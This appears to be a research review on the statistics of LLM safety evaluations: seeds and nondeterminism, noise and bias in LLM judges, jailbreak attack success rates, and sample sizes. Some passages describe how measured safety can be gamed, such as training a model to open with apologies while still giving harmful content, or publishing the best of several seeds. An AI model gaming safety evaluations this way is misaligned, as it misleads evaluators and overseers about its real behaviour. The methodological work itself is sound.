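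The fourth study gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Kadadekar took 55 cases in which the score had changed in the first study and ran them again on one type of GPU. The standard software changed 22 verdicts, while batch-invariant routines changed none and left the wording of every response the same. For these prompts and this setup, the order of addition was evidently responsible. The result doesn't show how often such changes happen, because Kadadekar chose cases that had already changed once. Even so, 33 of the 55 did not change again under the standard software, so the changes are hard to reproduce.

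Kadadekar concludes that evaluators should test refusals on the exact software and batch settings that users will get. That is sensible for a company testing its own product. For someone comparing published results, a rate of 0.16% is too small to explain most differences between models, although the fragile models, with rates near 2%, are worth checking.

### What a seed controls

At temperatures above zero there are two sources of variation, the random draws and the rounding. A seed fixes only the first.

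Most current software samples by a method that makes the seed's role easy to see. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain that the program generates a random number $g_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, scales it by the temperature, adds it to the token's score, and picks the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T\,g_i)$$

The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, so the result is equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities. At temperature zero, the random part disappears and decoding is greedy.

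In the two-token example, refusal has a score of 2 and compliance a score of 1. Suppose the temperature is 1 and a seed produces the random numbers 0.2 for refusal and 1.5 for compliance. The totals are 2.2 and 2.5, so the model complies, and it will comply again whenever the seed and scores are the same. Across all seeds, the model complies 27% of the time, which matches the softmax formula.

If the totals had been 2.500 and 2.501, a small rounding difference could have reversed them. Near-ties therefore occur at every temperature. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rounding changes token probabilities in four open models. The changes were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller for tokens near 0 or 1. Rounding is therefore most likely to affect borderline refusals, whether the evaluator samples or not.

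A shared seed can still make two runs very similar. Karvonen and colleagues had a second machine check each token of a response against its own calculation with the same seed, and over 98% matched. The second machine calculated each token from the first machine's preceding text, so one mismatch didn't affect the rest. If a machine generating its own text matched each token 98% of the time, it would reproduce a 300-token response only about 0.2% of the time, assuming mismatches were independent. At a 99.9% match rate, it would reproduce the response 74% of the time.

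### Where a seed stops working

A seed reproduces a response only if everything else that affects the scores or the draws is the same:

- A different type or number of GPUs can change the order of addition. Both had some effect in the tests by Yuan and colleagues.
- A new software version can change the arithmetic, or turn the same seed into different random numbers.
- A different batch can change the scores and sometimes the draws as well. LMSYS reports that the standard sampling function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, does not repeat reliably under batching. SGLang's deterministic mode replaces it with one that takes a separate seed for each request.
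- A provider can update the model without changing its name. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, list this among the reasons that identical requests get different outputs over time.

Evaluators can control the first three if they run an open model on their own machines, but they usually can't control any of them with a hosted model.

A working seed only repeats one draw, so it can also make an unusual result look reliable. If 100 prompts each have a compliance probability of 0.27, most seeds will give an attack success rate between 18% and 36%. A developer who tried ten seeds and published the lowest result would report about 20% on average, and anyone who reran that seed would get the same figure.

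### The same seed for two models

Evaluators sometimes give two models the same seed, hoping to make the comparison fairer. In principle, sharing random draws could make it much more precise. Suppose each response is a single token, and two models have compliance probabilities of 0.27 and 0.30 on every prompt. Their verdicts would differ on only 3% of prompts with the same random numbers, compared with 41% with separate draws. For 100 prompts, sharing would reduce the standard error of the difference in compliance rates from 6.4 percentage points to 1.7.

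Sharing a seed between two models doesn't keep real responses matched for long. The seed assigns a random number to each position in the vocabulary, and position 5,000 may be a different word in each model. Even if the vocabularies are the same, one model may begin "I'm sorry" and the other "I can't". From then on, the same random numbers act on different texts, so their effects on the two verdicts are mostly unrelated.

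With the same seed, closely related models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, may produce matching text for longer than unrelated models. For unrelated models, evaluators should assume that the draws are effectively independent, even if the code sets the same seed for both. Comparing the models prompt by prompt still removes the variation due to some prompts being harder than others, but that benefit comes from using the same prompts, not the same seed.

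### What providers let evaluators set

OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023. In its guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), now archived, OpenAI promised "(mostly) consistent" outputs for two models, both now old. Each response also came with a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI alters the system behind the model.

The seed setting's current status is less clear. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for the chat completion interface, says that the available settings differ between models, especially newer reasoning models, and recommends a different interface, Responses, for new projects. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that the older interface marks the seed as deprecated and that Responses has no seed setting. Evaluators should check the page for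 their specific model before planning a study around seeds.

Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, describes reproducibility with a fixed seed as best-effort. Its *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warned in 2024 that responses could vary even when both the seed and the fingerprint matched, and that longer responses were generally less repeatable. The effect of length is to be expected if each extra token brings another chance of a near-tie.

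Anthropic has been removing control over sampling. In its migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, the company told developers to set either temperature or top-p but not both. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the later Claude 5 Sonnet ignores both settings, as Claude Opus 4.7 does.

Exact reruns are therefore mostly limited to open models. An evaluator of a hosted model can keep the full responses so that others can check the verdicts, and can collect new responses to see whether the percentage stays similar. If the provider still supplies a fingerprint, a match helps rule out one explanation for a change but doesn't guarantee the same text.

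### Is exact repetition worth having?

Joshi and colleagues argue that making models deterministic is a mistake. A language model defines a probability distribution over responses, they say, and reducing it to one response per prompt hides the properties that matter most, including rare but dangerous responses. They add that determinism gives attackers an advantage, because a prompt that works once will work every time. They would rather have stable distributions, in which each outcome's frequency stays the same from one set of runs to the next.

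The objection is right about evaluations that collect one response per prompt, but it treats two separate choices as one. Batch-invariant routines make the scores repeatable without requiring greedy decoding. With SGLang's separate seeds, an evaluator could collect 1,000 responses to a prompt, each with a different seed. The share of unsafe responses would estimate the compliance probability as well as any other 1,000 draws, and the evaluator could reproduce every response.

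Joshi and colleagues concede that exact repetition is extremely valuable for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and for some scientific audits. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is much slower. If a model gives one dangerous response in 1,000, a developer who can reproduce that response can look for the step where the model went wrong and test whether a fix works. Without exact repetition, the developer may see only refusals in the next hundred attempts.

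Auditors can also use near-exact repetition to check whether a service runs the model it claims to. Karvonen and colleagues compare a provider's tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would choose under the same seed. From 300 tokens, their method could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original. It can also detect faults in the sampling software. They cite a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented the most probable tokens from being chosen and led to errors such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. A safety evaluation run during such a fault would test a system that the developer did not intend to release.

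## How much of the variation comes from the judge?

The result of a safety evaluation could change between runs even if the tested model gave the same responses each time, because the judge might label them differently. Many evaluations use a language model as the judge, and it often samples its words as the tested model does.

A judge's errors can be random, where the same response gets different verdicts on different occasions, or systematic, where the judge misreads a certain type of response in the same direction every time. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge as an imperfect stand-in for an "oracle", such as an expert who decides whether a response breaks a company's policy. They worry more about systematic error, because confidence intervals and significance tests account only for random variation.

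### The same response, different verdicts

Random judge error is easiest to see when the judge grades identical text more than once. This happened in *The Instability of Safety*, where some prompts got five identical responses under greedy decoding. Any difference between the five verdicts on such a prompt must come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
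|---|---|---|
| Prompts with five identical greedy responses | 643 | 154 |
| Of these, prompts with mixed verdicts | 1 (0.2%) | 9 (5.8%) |
| Pairs of identical responses with different verdicts, all temperatures | 0.44% | 3.61% |

The judge was much less consistent on Qwen's responses than on Llama's. At least 9 of the 81 Qwen prompts that flipped under greedy decoding flipped because of the judge. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen's responses, that alone would have produced mixed verdicts on about 51 of the 876 prompts. For Llama, the same calculation gives one or two prompts, out of about 45 that flipped. These estimates are rough because they are based on prompts that got identical responses, which may not be typical, but they suggest that judge noise could explain many of Qwen's flips and almost none of Llama's.

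Evaluators can easily overlook the judge's settings. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes aisev, a program for running safety evaluations. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev calls its judge without setting a temperature or seed, so the judge runs at the provider's default temperature of 1. On borderline items, the judge switched between pass and fail across 20 identical runs, and disagreement on a single item reached about 50%.

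Tamba then made 690 calls to models from two providers under several settings. Temperature zero reduced the switching, but one or two of seven borderline items still got different verdicts when Tamba forced the judge to take the most probable token at every step. Near-ties between tokens can affect a judge's scores just as they affect the tested model's. Because Tamba chose borderline items, the result doesn't show how often verdicts would change across a whole evaluation. Some judges don't let evaluators set the temperature, so even this partial remedy isn't always available.

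*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured judge noise on 29 general tasks, such as writing and coding, rather than safety tasks. Two OpenAI models judged the same pair of responses to each task 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The table shows how often a verdict differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task.

| Judge | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
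| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

The rate varied widely between tasks. At temperature 1, the median rate was 4% with GPT-4o-mini and 6% with GPT-4.1-mini, but 8 of the 29 tasks had rates above 20% with each judge. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes a change of verdict more likely. The study also shuffled the order of the two responses, and GPT-4o-mini tended to pick whichever came first, so some changes may come from the order rather than from sampling. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a judge would change its verdict on a plain refusal.

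Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that judges also changed their votes when comparing the safety of two responses, even at temperature zero. They point out that a changed vote may not be a fault, because it can mean that the two responses are about equally safe. They recommend repeating the judgment and averaging the results, which shows how close the case is.

### What ten unanimous verdicts measure

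Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, argue that judge noise makes published attack success rates too high. They tested four jailbreak methods on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard as judges. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned a verdict of "harmful" every time they ran it. Running the judge ten times instead of once lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of method, model and judge, but did not lower it when the judge's temperature was zero.

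Monteuuis and colleagues conclude, convincingly, that the judge's randomness caused the entire fall. The ten verdicts therefore seem to concern one saved response. If the models had written a new response for each verdict, some of those responses would probably have been safe, and the rate would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge. The verdicts measure how consistently the judge labels that saved response, so the experiment can't show how consistently the jailbreak works.

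Requiring ten unanimous verdicts is not necessarily more accurate than using one, either. In an example from the paper, a judge always labels seven of ten responses harmful and labels the other three harmful half the time. Using one verdict per response gives an average attack success rate of 85%, while requiring ten unanimous verdicts gives almost exactly 70%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether the three borderline responses are really harmful, which repeated verdicts cannot settle. The stricter rule can also discard real successes, because a judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time.

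The paper contradicts itself about the effect of raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1. Its introduction states that this inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points, but its results section reports that it lowers success by 15 to 54 points. The numbers in the results section do not support the claim of inflation. The largest drop was from 86% to 32%, when ten verdicts had to agree. Requiring unanimity would produce a drop, because a judge that labels a response harmful 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

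The size of the test set is also unclear. The results section refers to ten prompts, but the appendix gives confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. JailbreakBench, the source of the prompts, has only 100 harmful requests. Ten prompts with five seeds each would give 50 runs, so a fall of 12 points would be six runs. The margin of error around a rate of 86% would be about 10 points for 50 independent runs and about 1 point for 5,000. A stricter rule can only lower the rate, but the size of the fall could be quite different on a larger set.

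### How judge errors distort a percentage

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of a model's responses is unsafe. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it labels unsafe. Out of $N$ responses, $\alpha N$ are unsafe, and the judge correctly labels TPR × $\alpha N$ of them. The other $(1-\alpha)N$ are safe, and the judge wrongly labels FPR × $(1-\alpha)N$ of those unsafe. Adding the two groups and dividing by $N$ gives the formula that appears in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*:

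$$\text{expected measured rate} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Two equally safe models can get different scores if the judge misclassifies one model's responses more often. For example, if Model A refuses in one sentence and Model B discusses the topic at length before declining, the judge might sometimes classify Model B's refusals as help.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
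| True share of unsafe responses | 10% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 12% |
| Unsafe responses labelled unsafe, as a share of all responses | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Safe responses labelled unsafe, as a share of all responses | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| Expected measured rate | 10.8% | 19.8% |

The 9-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Testing more prompts would narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong values, making the difference look more certain.

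If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, it usually preserves their order but shrinks the difference between them. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, true rates of 10% and 20% would be measured as 13.5% and 22%.

False positives matter most when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 2% of both safe and unsafe responses. If only 1% of a model's responses are unsafe, the measured rate will be about 3%, because there are 99 times as many safe responses to mislabel as unsafe ones. Random errors in individual verdicts therefore don't necessarily cancel out in the total.

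Real judges seem to have different error rates for different models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared four judges with human labels on a set of responses that was half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. On responses to plain requests, one judge's accuracy was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.

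These figures make judges look worse than they would in an ordinary evaluation. Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels only for responses that another automatic judge had already labelled harmful, so the set left out most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. Among 6,642 such responses, the human labellers rated 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also reports that labels became rarer as the level of harm rose, which fits the counts.)

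Writing style can also cause systematic error. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges and found that biases can distort their verdicts on which source of responses is safer. Schwinn and colleagues cite the study's finding that an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A developer could therefore improve a model's measured safety by training it to apologise more, even if it then gave the same harmful information.

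### When judges apply different standards

In Larsen's data, two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and agreed on 89.1% of them. In 940 cases, Llama 3.1 70B labelled a response a refusal and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled it compliance. The reverse happened only 6 times. If the judges had applied the same standard and made similar random errors, these two counts would have been close. As a result, the compliance rate was 5.6% with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 8.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

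Differences between jailbreak evaluations can be far larger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. A keyword judge counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each response a risk score. The third judge, Qwen3-30B, checked whether the response was a refusal, then rated how specific and how convincing it was, each from 1 to 5. Under the published scoring method, a response that isn't a refusal counts as a success if its two ratings add up to more than 6.

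The judges disagreed most about a method that translates requests into languages with little training data:

| Judge | Successes out of 150 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4 | 2.7% |

The method ranked first of the eight under the keyword judge and last under Qwen3-30B. A review of 50 responses from one of the models, Vicuna, explains much of the difference. In 31 of them, the model only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help with the request.

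A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. The keyword judge has no random error, since it always gives the same verdict on the same text, but in this case it was badly wrong. It also wasn't simply the most lenient judge in a fixed order of strictness. For another method, based on fictional scenarios, the trained classifier counted no successes while Qwen3-30B counted 56 out of 150.

The comparison does not completely isolate the judge's effect. When a method produced several responses, the keyword judge counted a success if any of them passed, but the classifier scored only one, chosen by a separate program. Nguyen and colleagues also had no independent human labels for measuring Qwen3-30B's errors, so the 2.7% figure, though more plausible than 96.0%, may still be wrong.

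Judges also disagree more about some kinds of harm than others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same two groups of responses. The judges' verdicts were generally closer on violence and similar harms than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Re-running the judge would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about the standard for calling a response unsafe.

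### False positives over many tries

Judge errors accumulate in an any-of-K rate. If the judge wrongly labels each safe response unsafe with probability $f$, independently, the chance of at least one false success among $K$ safe responses is $1-(1-f)^K$. The table shows this probability for a model that never gives an unsafe answer.

| Responses per request | False successes at $f$ = 1% | False successes at $f$ = 0.05% |
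|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 4.9% |

If a judge labels 99% of safe responses correctly, 100 tries per request would make this perfectly safe model appear to answer almost two thirds of harmful requests. To keep that figure below 5%, the judge could mislabel only about one safe response in 2,000. The figure would grow more slowly with the number of tries if the judge's errors were clustered on a few requests, as it does when unsafe answers are clustered.

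Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. The keyword judge counted all of the requests as answered, the trained classifier counted 80% and Qwen3-30B counted 50%. Some responses were incoherent but happened to contain words from the request, which a keyword judge would count as an answer. The experiment didn't measure any judge's false positive rate, but a rate of 5% would produce at least one false success on more than 99% of requests after 100 tries.

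These errors most inflate the success rates of jailbreak methods that rely on many tries. Schwinn and colleagues studied one that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate of the methods they tested, but the lowest after they multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its unsafe verdicts that human labellers confirmed.

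They recommend collecting several responses with unsafe verdicts for each request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22%, as in their full set of labels, one such response has a 22% chance of being really harmful. With ten, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to 92% if the judge's errors are independent, but it is lower if the judge could misread all ten for the same reason.

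### Measuring judge noise with saved responses

An evaluator can separate the judge's randomness from the model's by sending each saved response to the judge several times, with the same instructions and settings. The evaluator then compares how often two verdicts disagree on the same response with how often they disagree on two separate responses to the same prompt.

Let $q$ be the chance that the judge labels a particular response unsafe, and $\bar q$ the average of $q$ over the model's responses to one prompt. Then

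$$\underbrace{2\bar q(1-\bar q)}_{\text{two fresh responses}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } 2q(1-q)}_{\text{same response, judged twice}} + \underbrace{2\,\text{Var}(q)}_{\text{change of response}}$$

Suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt are answers that the judge labels unsafe 90% of the time, and half are refusals that it labels unsafe 10% of the time. Two independently sampled responses get different verdicts 50% of the time, compared with 18% for a single response judged twice. The judge therefore accounts for 18 of the 50 percentage points, and the model for the other 32.

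The sample should include ordinary responses as well as borderline ones, or the evaluator will overestimate the noise. It should also cover every model in the comparison, since Larsen's judge was much noisier on Qwen's responses than on Llama's. If the judge is an open model that replies with a single word, the evaluator can calculate $q$ directly from the judge's token probabilities.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) includes a small check of this kind for a judge that gives numerical scores. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The judge scored each of 30 saved responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average of the five scores ranked the responses about equally well at every temperature,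 with a rank correlation of about 0.88. But the 30 responses came from only three widely separated levels, so the check is weak evidence of how well the judge would rank similar responses.

Raw agreement can make a judge look more reliable than it is when most responses have the same label. Larsen's two judges agreed 89.1% of the time, but both called most responses refusals, so they would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, gives the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved:

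$$\kappa = \frac{0.891-0.712}{1-0.712} \approx 0.62$$

In a more extreme case, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that one judge gave the same safety verdict on financial and similar advice across translations 98.7% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Such corrected measures can be unstable when one label is very common, so the researchers report both figures.

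Re-judging identical text cannot reveal an error that the judge makes every time, so evaluators also need to change features of the text that should not affect the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) introduces open-source software for such tests. In its preliminary results, no judge configuration was uniformly reliable, and small changes in formatting or wording could affect verdicts.

### What votes and human checks can repair

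A majority vote among repeated verdicts reduces random error if the judge is usually right about the response, but makes the final verdict more likely to be wrong if the judge is usually wrong.

| Chance that one verdict is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 30% | 22% | 8% |

The middle row shows why borderline responses need so many votes. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 verdicts to reach 95% on average. On the less consistent half of the tasks, it took 15 verdicts to reach even 90%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

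Asking for a second verdict on every response labelled unsafe can greatly reduce false positives. If each safe response has an independent 1% chance of an unsafe verdict, requiring two in a row cuts that chance to 0.01%, and the chance of at least one false success in 100 safe responses falls from 63% to 1%. If the judge instead mislabels the same 1% of safe responses every time, a second verdict removes none of these errors. Requiring two verdicts also removes some real successes, because a judge that recognises an unsafe response 90% of the time will do so twice only 81% of the time, if its verdicts are independent.

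A panel of different judges can correct errors that only one of them makes, but the judges tested by Schwinn and colleagues tended to make the same errors. On responses that three judges had all judged wrongly, the fourth was right only 17% to 30% of the time in the cases they report. If the errors were independent, its accuracy would have stayed near its overall level of just over half. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

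Human checks can reveal systematic error if people also read responses the judge called safe. Suppose a judge labels 100 of 1,000 responses unsafe and reviewers confirm 60 of them. Multiplying the judge's 10% rate by its 60% precision gives a corrected rate of 6%. If the reviewers then read a random 100 of the other 900 responses and find 2 unsafe ones, the judge has probably missed about 18 in total, which raises the estimate to 7.8%. Because the sample is small, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 63. The precision correction by Schwinn and colleagues doesn't include a check of responses judged safe, so it can lower an attack success rate but not raise it.

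With both error rates in hand, an evaluator can rearrange the earlier formula to estimate the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For Model B in the example, this gives (19.8 − 12)/(90 − 12), or 10%, the correct rate. Using Model A's false positive rate for Model B would give about 20%, so reviewers need to check a sample from each model.

People can also disagree about what they are checking. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to judge whether the model complied, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work. A reviewer who asked whether the response would help someone cause harm would confirm fewer successes. Correcting a judge with human labels can therefore only bring it closer to the definition the labellers were given.

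## How many prompts and repeated runs are enough, and what should be reported?

Even with a perfect judge, a measured rate has random error from both the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses. Repeated runs reduce only the error from sampling responses. How many prompts and runs an evaluator needs therefore depends on whether the result should describe the tested prompts or similar untested ones.

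### The error in an average rate

Suppose an evaluator collects $K$ independent responses to each of $n$ prompts, and prompt $i$ has compliance probability $c_i$. The share of unsafe responses to that prompt has an average of $c_i$ and a variance of $c_i(1-c_i)/K$. Averaging over the prompts gives the variance of the overall rate if the prompts stay the same:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{same prompts}} = \frac{\text{mean of } c(1-c)}{nK}$$

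If the evaluator drew the prompts at random from a larger collection, a new draw would also change the average compliance probability. This adds $\text{Var}(c)/n$:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{new prompts}} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{mean of } c(1-c)}{K}\right]$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance.

Suppose a model always refuses 160 of 200 prompts, always complies with 20, and complies half the time with the other 20. The expected compliance rate is 15%. The compliance probabilities $c$ have a variance of 0.1025, and the mean of $c(1-c)$ is 0.025. With one response per prompt, the standard error for new prompts is $\sqrt{(0.1025+0.025)/200}$, or 2.5 percentage points.

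| Responses per prompt | Standard error, same 200 prompts | Standard error, 200 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 0.35 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 0.11 points | 2.3 points |

Repeating runs makes the estimate for these 200 prompts more precise but does little to improve the estimate for other prompts, which requires testing more prompts. If the evaluator collected the same total of 2,000 responses from 2,000 different prompts, the standard error for new prompts would be 0.8 points instead of 2.3.

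A common mistake is to treat ten responses to each of 200 prompts as 2,000 independent results, which also gives 0.8. The correct figure is nearly three times as large for new prompts and less than half as large for the same prompts.

With one response per prompt, the expression in brackets adds up to $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the expected rate. This gives the formula $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, which is correct for new prompts. But a single run cannot show how much of the total comes from each source. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, makes the same point about its own data and so uses three runs.

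### Which prompts the result describes

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two targets benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) and generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and the usual formula makes intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. In the example above, that formula would give a standard error of 2.5 points instead of the correct 1.1.

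Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that estimating performance on a fixed set of questions is suitable only when those specific questions matter, as in a driving test whose questions are public. A safety equivalent might be a list of known jailbreaks that a developer reruns after every update. For most evaluations, Wang says, people care about the underlying ability, so the error estimate has to include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for confidence intervals that reflect only the variation between runs.

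The standard error for new prompts assumes random sampling from a larger collection, which is rarely how safety benchmarks are built. People usually write or select harmful requests by hand, so the larger collection is imaginary, and the standard error describes other prompts that the same people might have chosen in the same way. It does not cover the difference between those prompts and the requests that real users send.

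### Spending a fixed budget

We can also use the formula to work out how large a test needs to be. The next table gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen margin of error, meaning 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate. It assumes the same mix of compliance probabilities as the example.

| 95% margin for new prompts | Prompts needed, 1 response each | Prompts needed, 10 responses each |
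|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 196 | 162 |
| ±3 points | 545 | 449 |
| ±2 points | 1,225 | 1,009 |

When an evaluator wants to estimate the average rate on new prompts and can collect only a fixed number of responses, the best use of them is one response to each of many prompts. Collecting ten responses per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed for the same precision by less than a fifth, but multiplies the total number of responses by about eight. If the evaluator wants to estimate only the rate on the same 200 prompts, five responses to each are enough for a margin of ±1 point.

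Repeats are more useful when many prompts are borderline. In Miller's example, where probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two responses per prompt reduce the variance for new prompts by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds. In the 200-prompt example, repeats can reduce it by at most about a fifth, because most of the prompts always get the same verdict.

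They are also more useful when prompts are expensive. If writing and checking one new prompt costs as much as $w$ responses, the most efficient number of responses per prompt is

$$K = \sqrt{w \times \frac{\text{mean of } c(1-c)}{\text{Var}(c)}}$$

In the example, this gives about five responses per prompt when a new prompt costs as much as 100 responses. Other goals, such as estimating an any-of-K rate or identifying borderline prompts, need repeats whatever the cost. *The Instability of Safety* recommends collecting at least three responses per prompt, but for verdicts on individual prompts rather than for the overall rate. Repeats also help more when evaluators compare two models on the same prompts.

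A team without the resources to repeat every test case can repeat a subset, which is a sensible way to estimate the variation between runs without giving up coverage. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran all 155 of its test cases for AI agents once and then ran 60 of them twice more. The number of successful attacks varied by at most one in 27 of 30 risk categories, but this is less informative than it looks because the 60 cases included only about two per category, which left little room for a larger change. The share of individual cases whose verdict changed would be a better measure.

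More prompts cannot remove an error that comes from the judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* gives a formula for comparisons between systems that includes the number of judges, $J$:

$$\text{error variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt, judge}}}{nJ} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nJK}$$

The first two terms reflect how much the systems' relative scores depend on the prompt and on the judge. The third reflects particular combinations of prompt and judge, and the fourth is the remaining variation between runs. An evaluator with one judge can shrink the other three terms as far as the budget allows, but not the judge term.

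### When responses or prompts come in groups

Ten responses to one prompt are a cluster, a group of results that tend to be alike. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a correction for this likeness. If $s_{i,g}$ is result $i$ in cluster $g$, $\bar s$ is the overall average and $N$ is the total number of results, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}_{\text{naive}}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_g \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (s_{i,g}-\bar s)(s_{j,g}-\bar s)$$

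The sum covers every pair of results in the same cluster. If results in a cluster usually fall on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations from it are mostly positive and the standard error rises. In the 200-prompt example with ten runs, the correction raises the standard error from 0.8 to 2.3 points.

When every prompt has the same number of responses, an easier calculation gives practically the same answer. The evaluator averages the responses to each prompt, finds the standard deviation of the 200 averages, and divides it by $\sqrt{200}$.

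A third method is to resample whole prompts, a form of the bootstrap. A program draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten responses to each. It calculates the rate, then repeats the process thousands of times. The standard deviation of the resulting rates estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form an interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that does this. Resampling individual responses instead of prompts would give the wrong answer of 0.8. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but it helps with more complicated estimates, such as forecasts of an any-of-K rate beyond the number of responses collected.

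Different prompts can form clusters too. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on ordinary benchmarks, with and without accounting for clustering. Accounting for it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which translates the same maths questions into several languages. Safety benchmarks that paraphrase or translate each harmful request are clustered in the same way.

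The design effect, a standard quantity from survey research, shows how much information clustering removes. For clusters of $m$ results it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. In the 200-prompt example, $\rho$ is 0.80 for responses to the same prompt, so ten runs have a design effect of 8.2. The 2,000 responses are worth about 243 independent ones, while the first run alone was worth 200.

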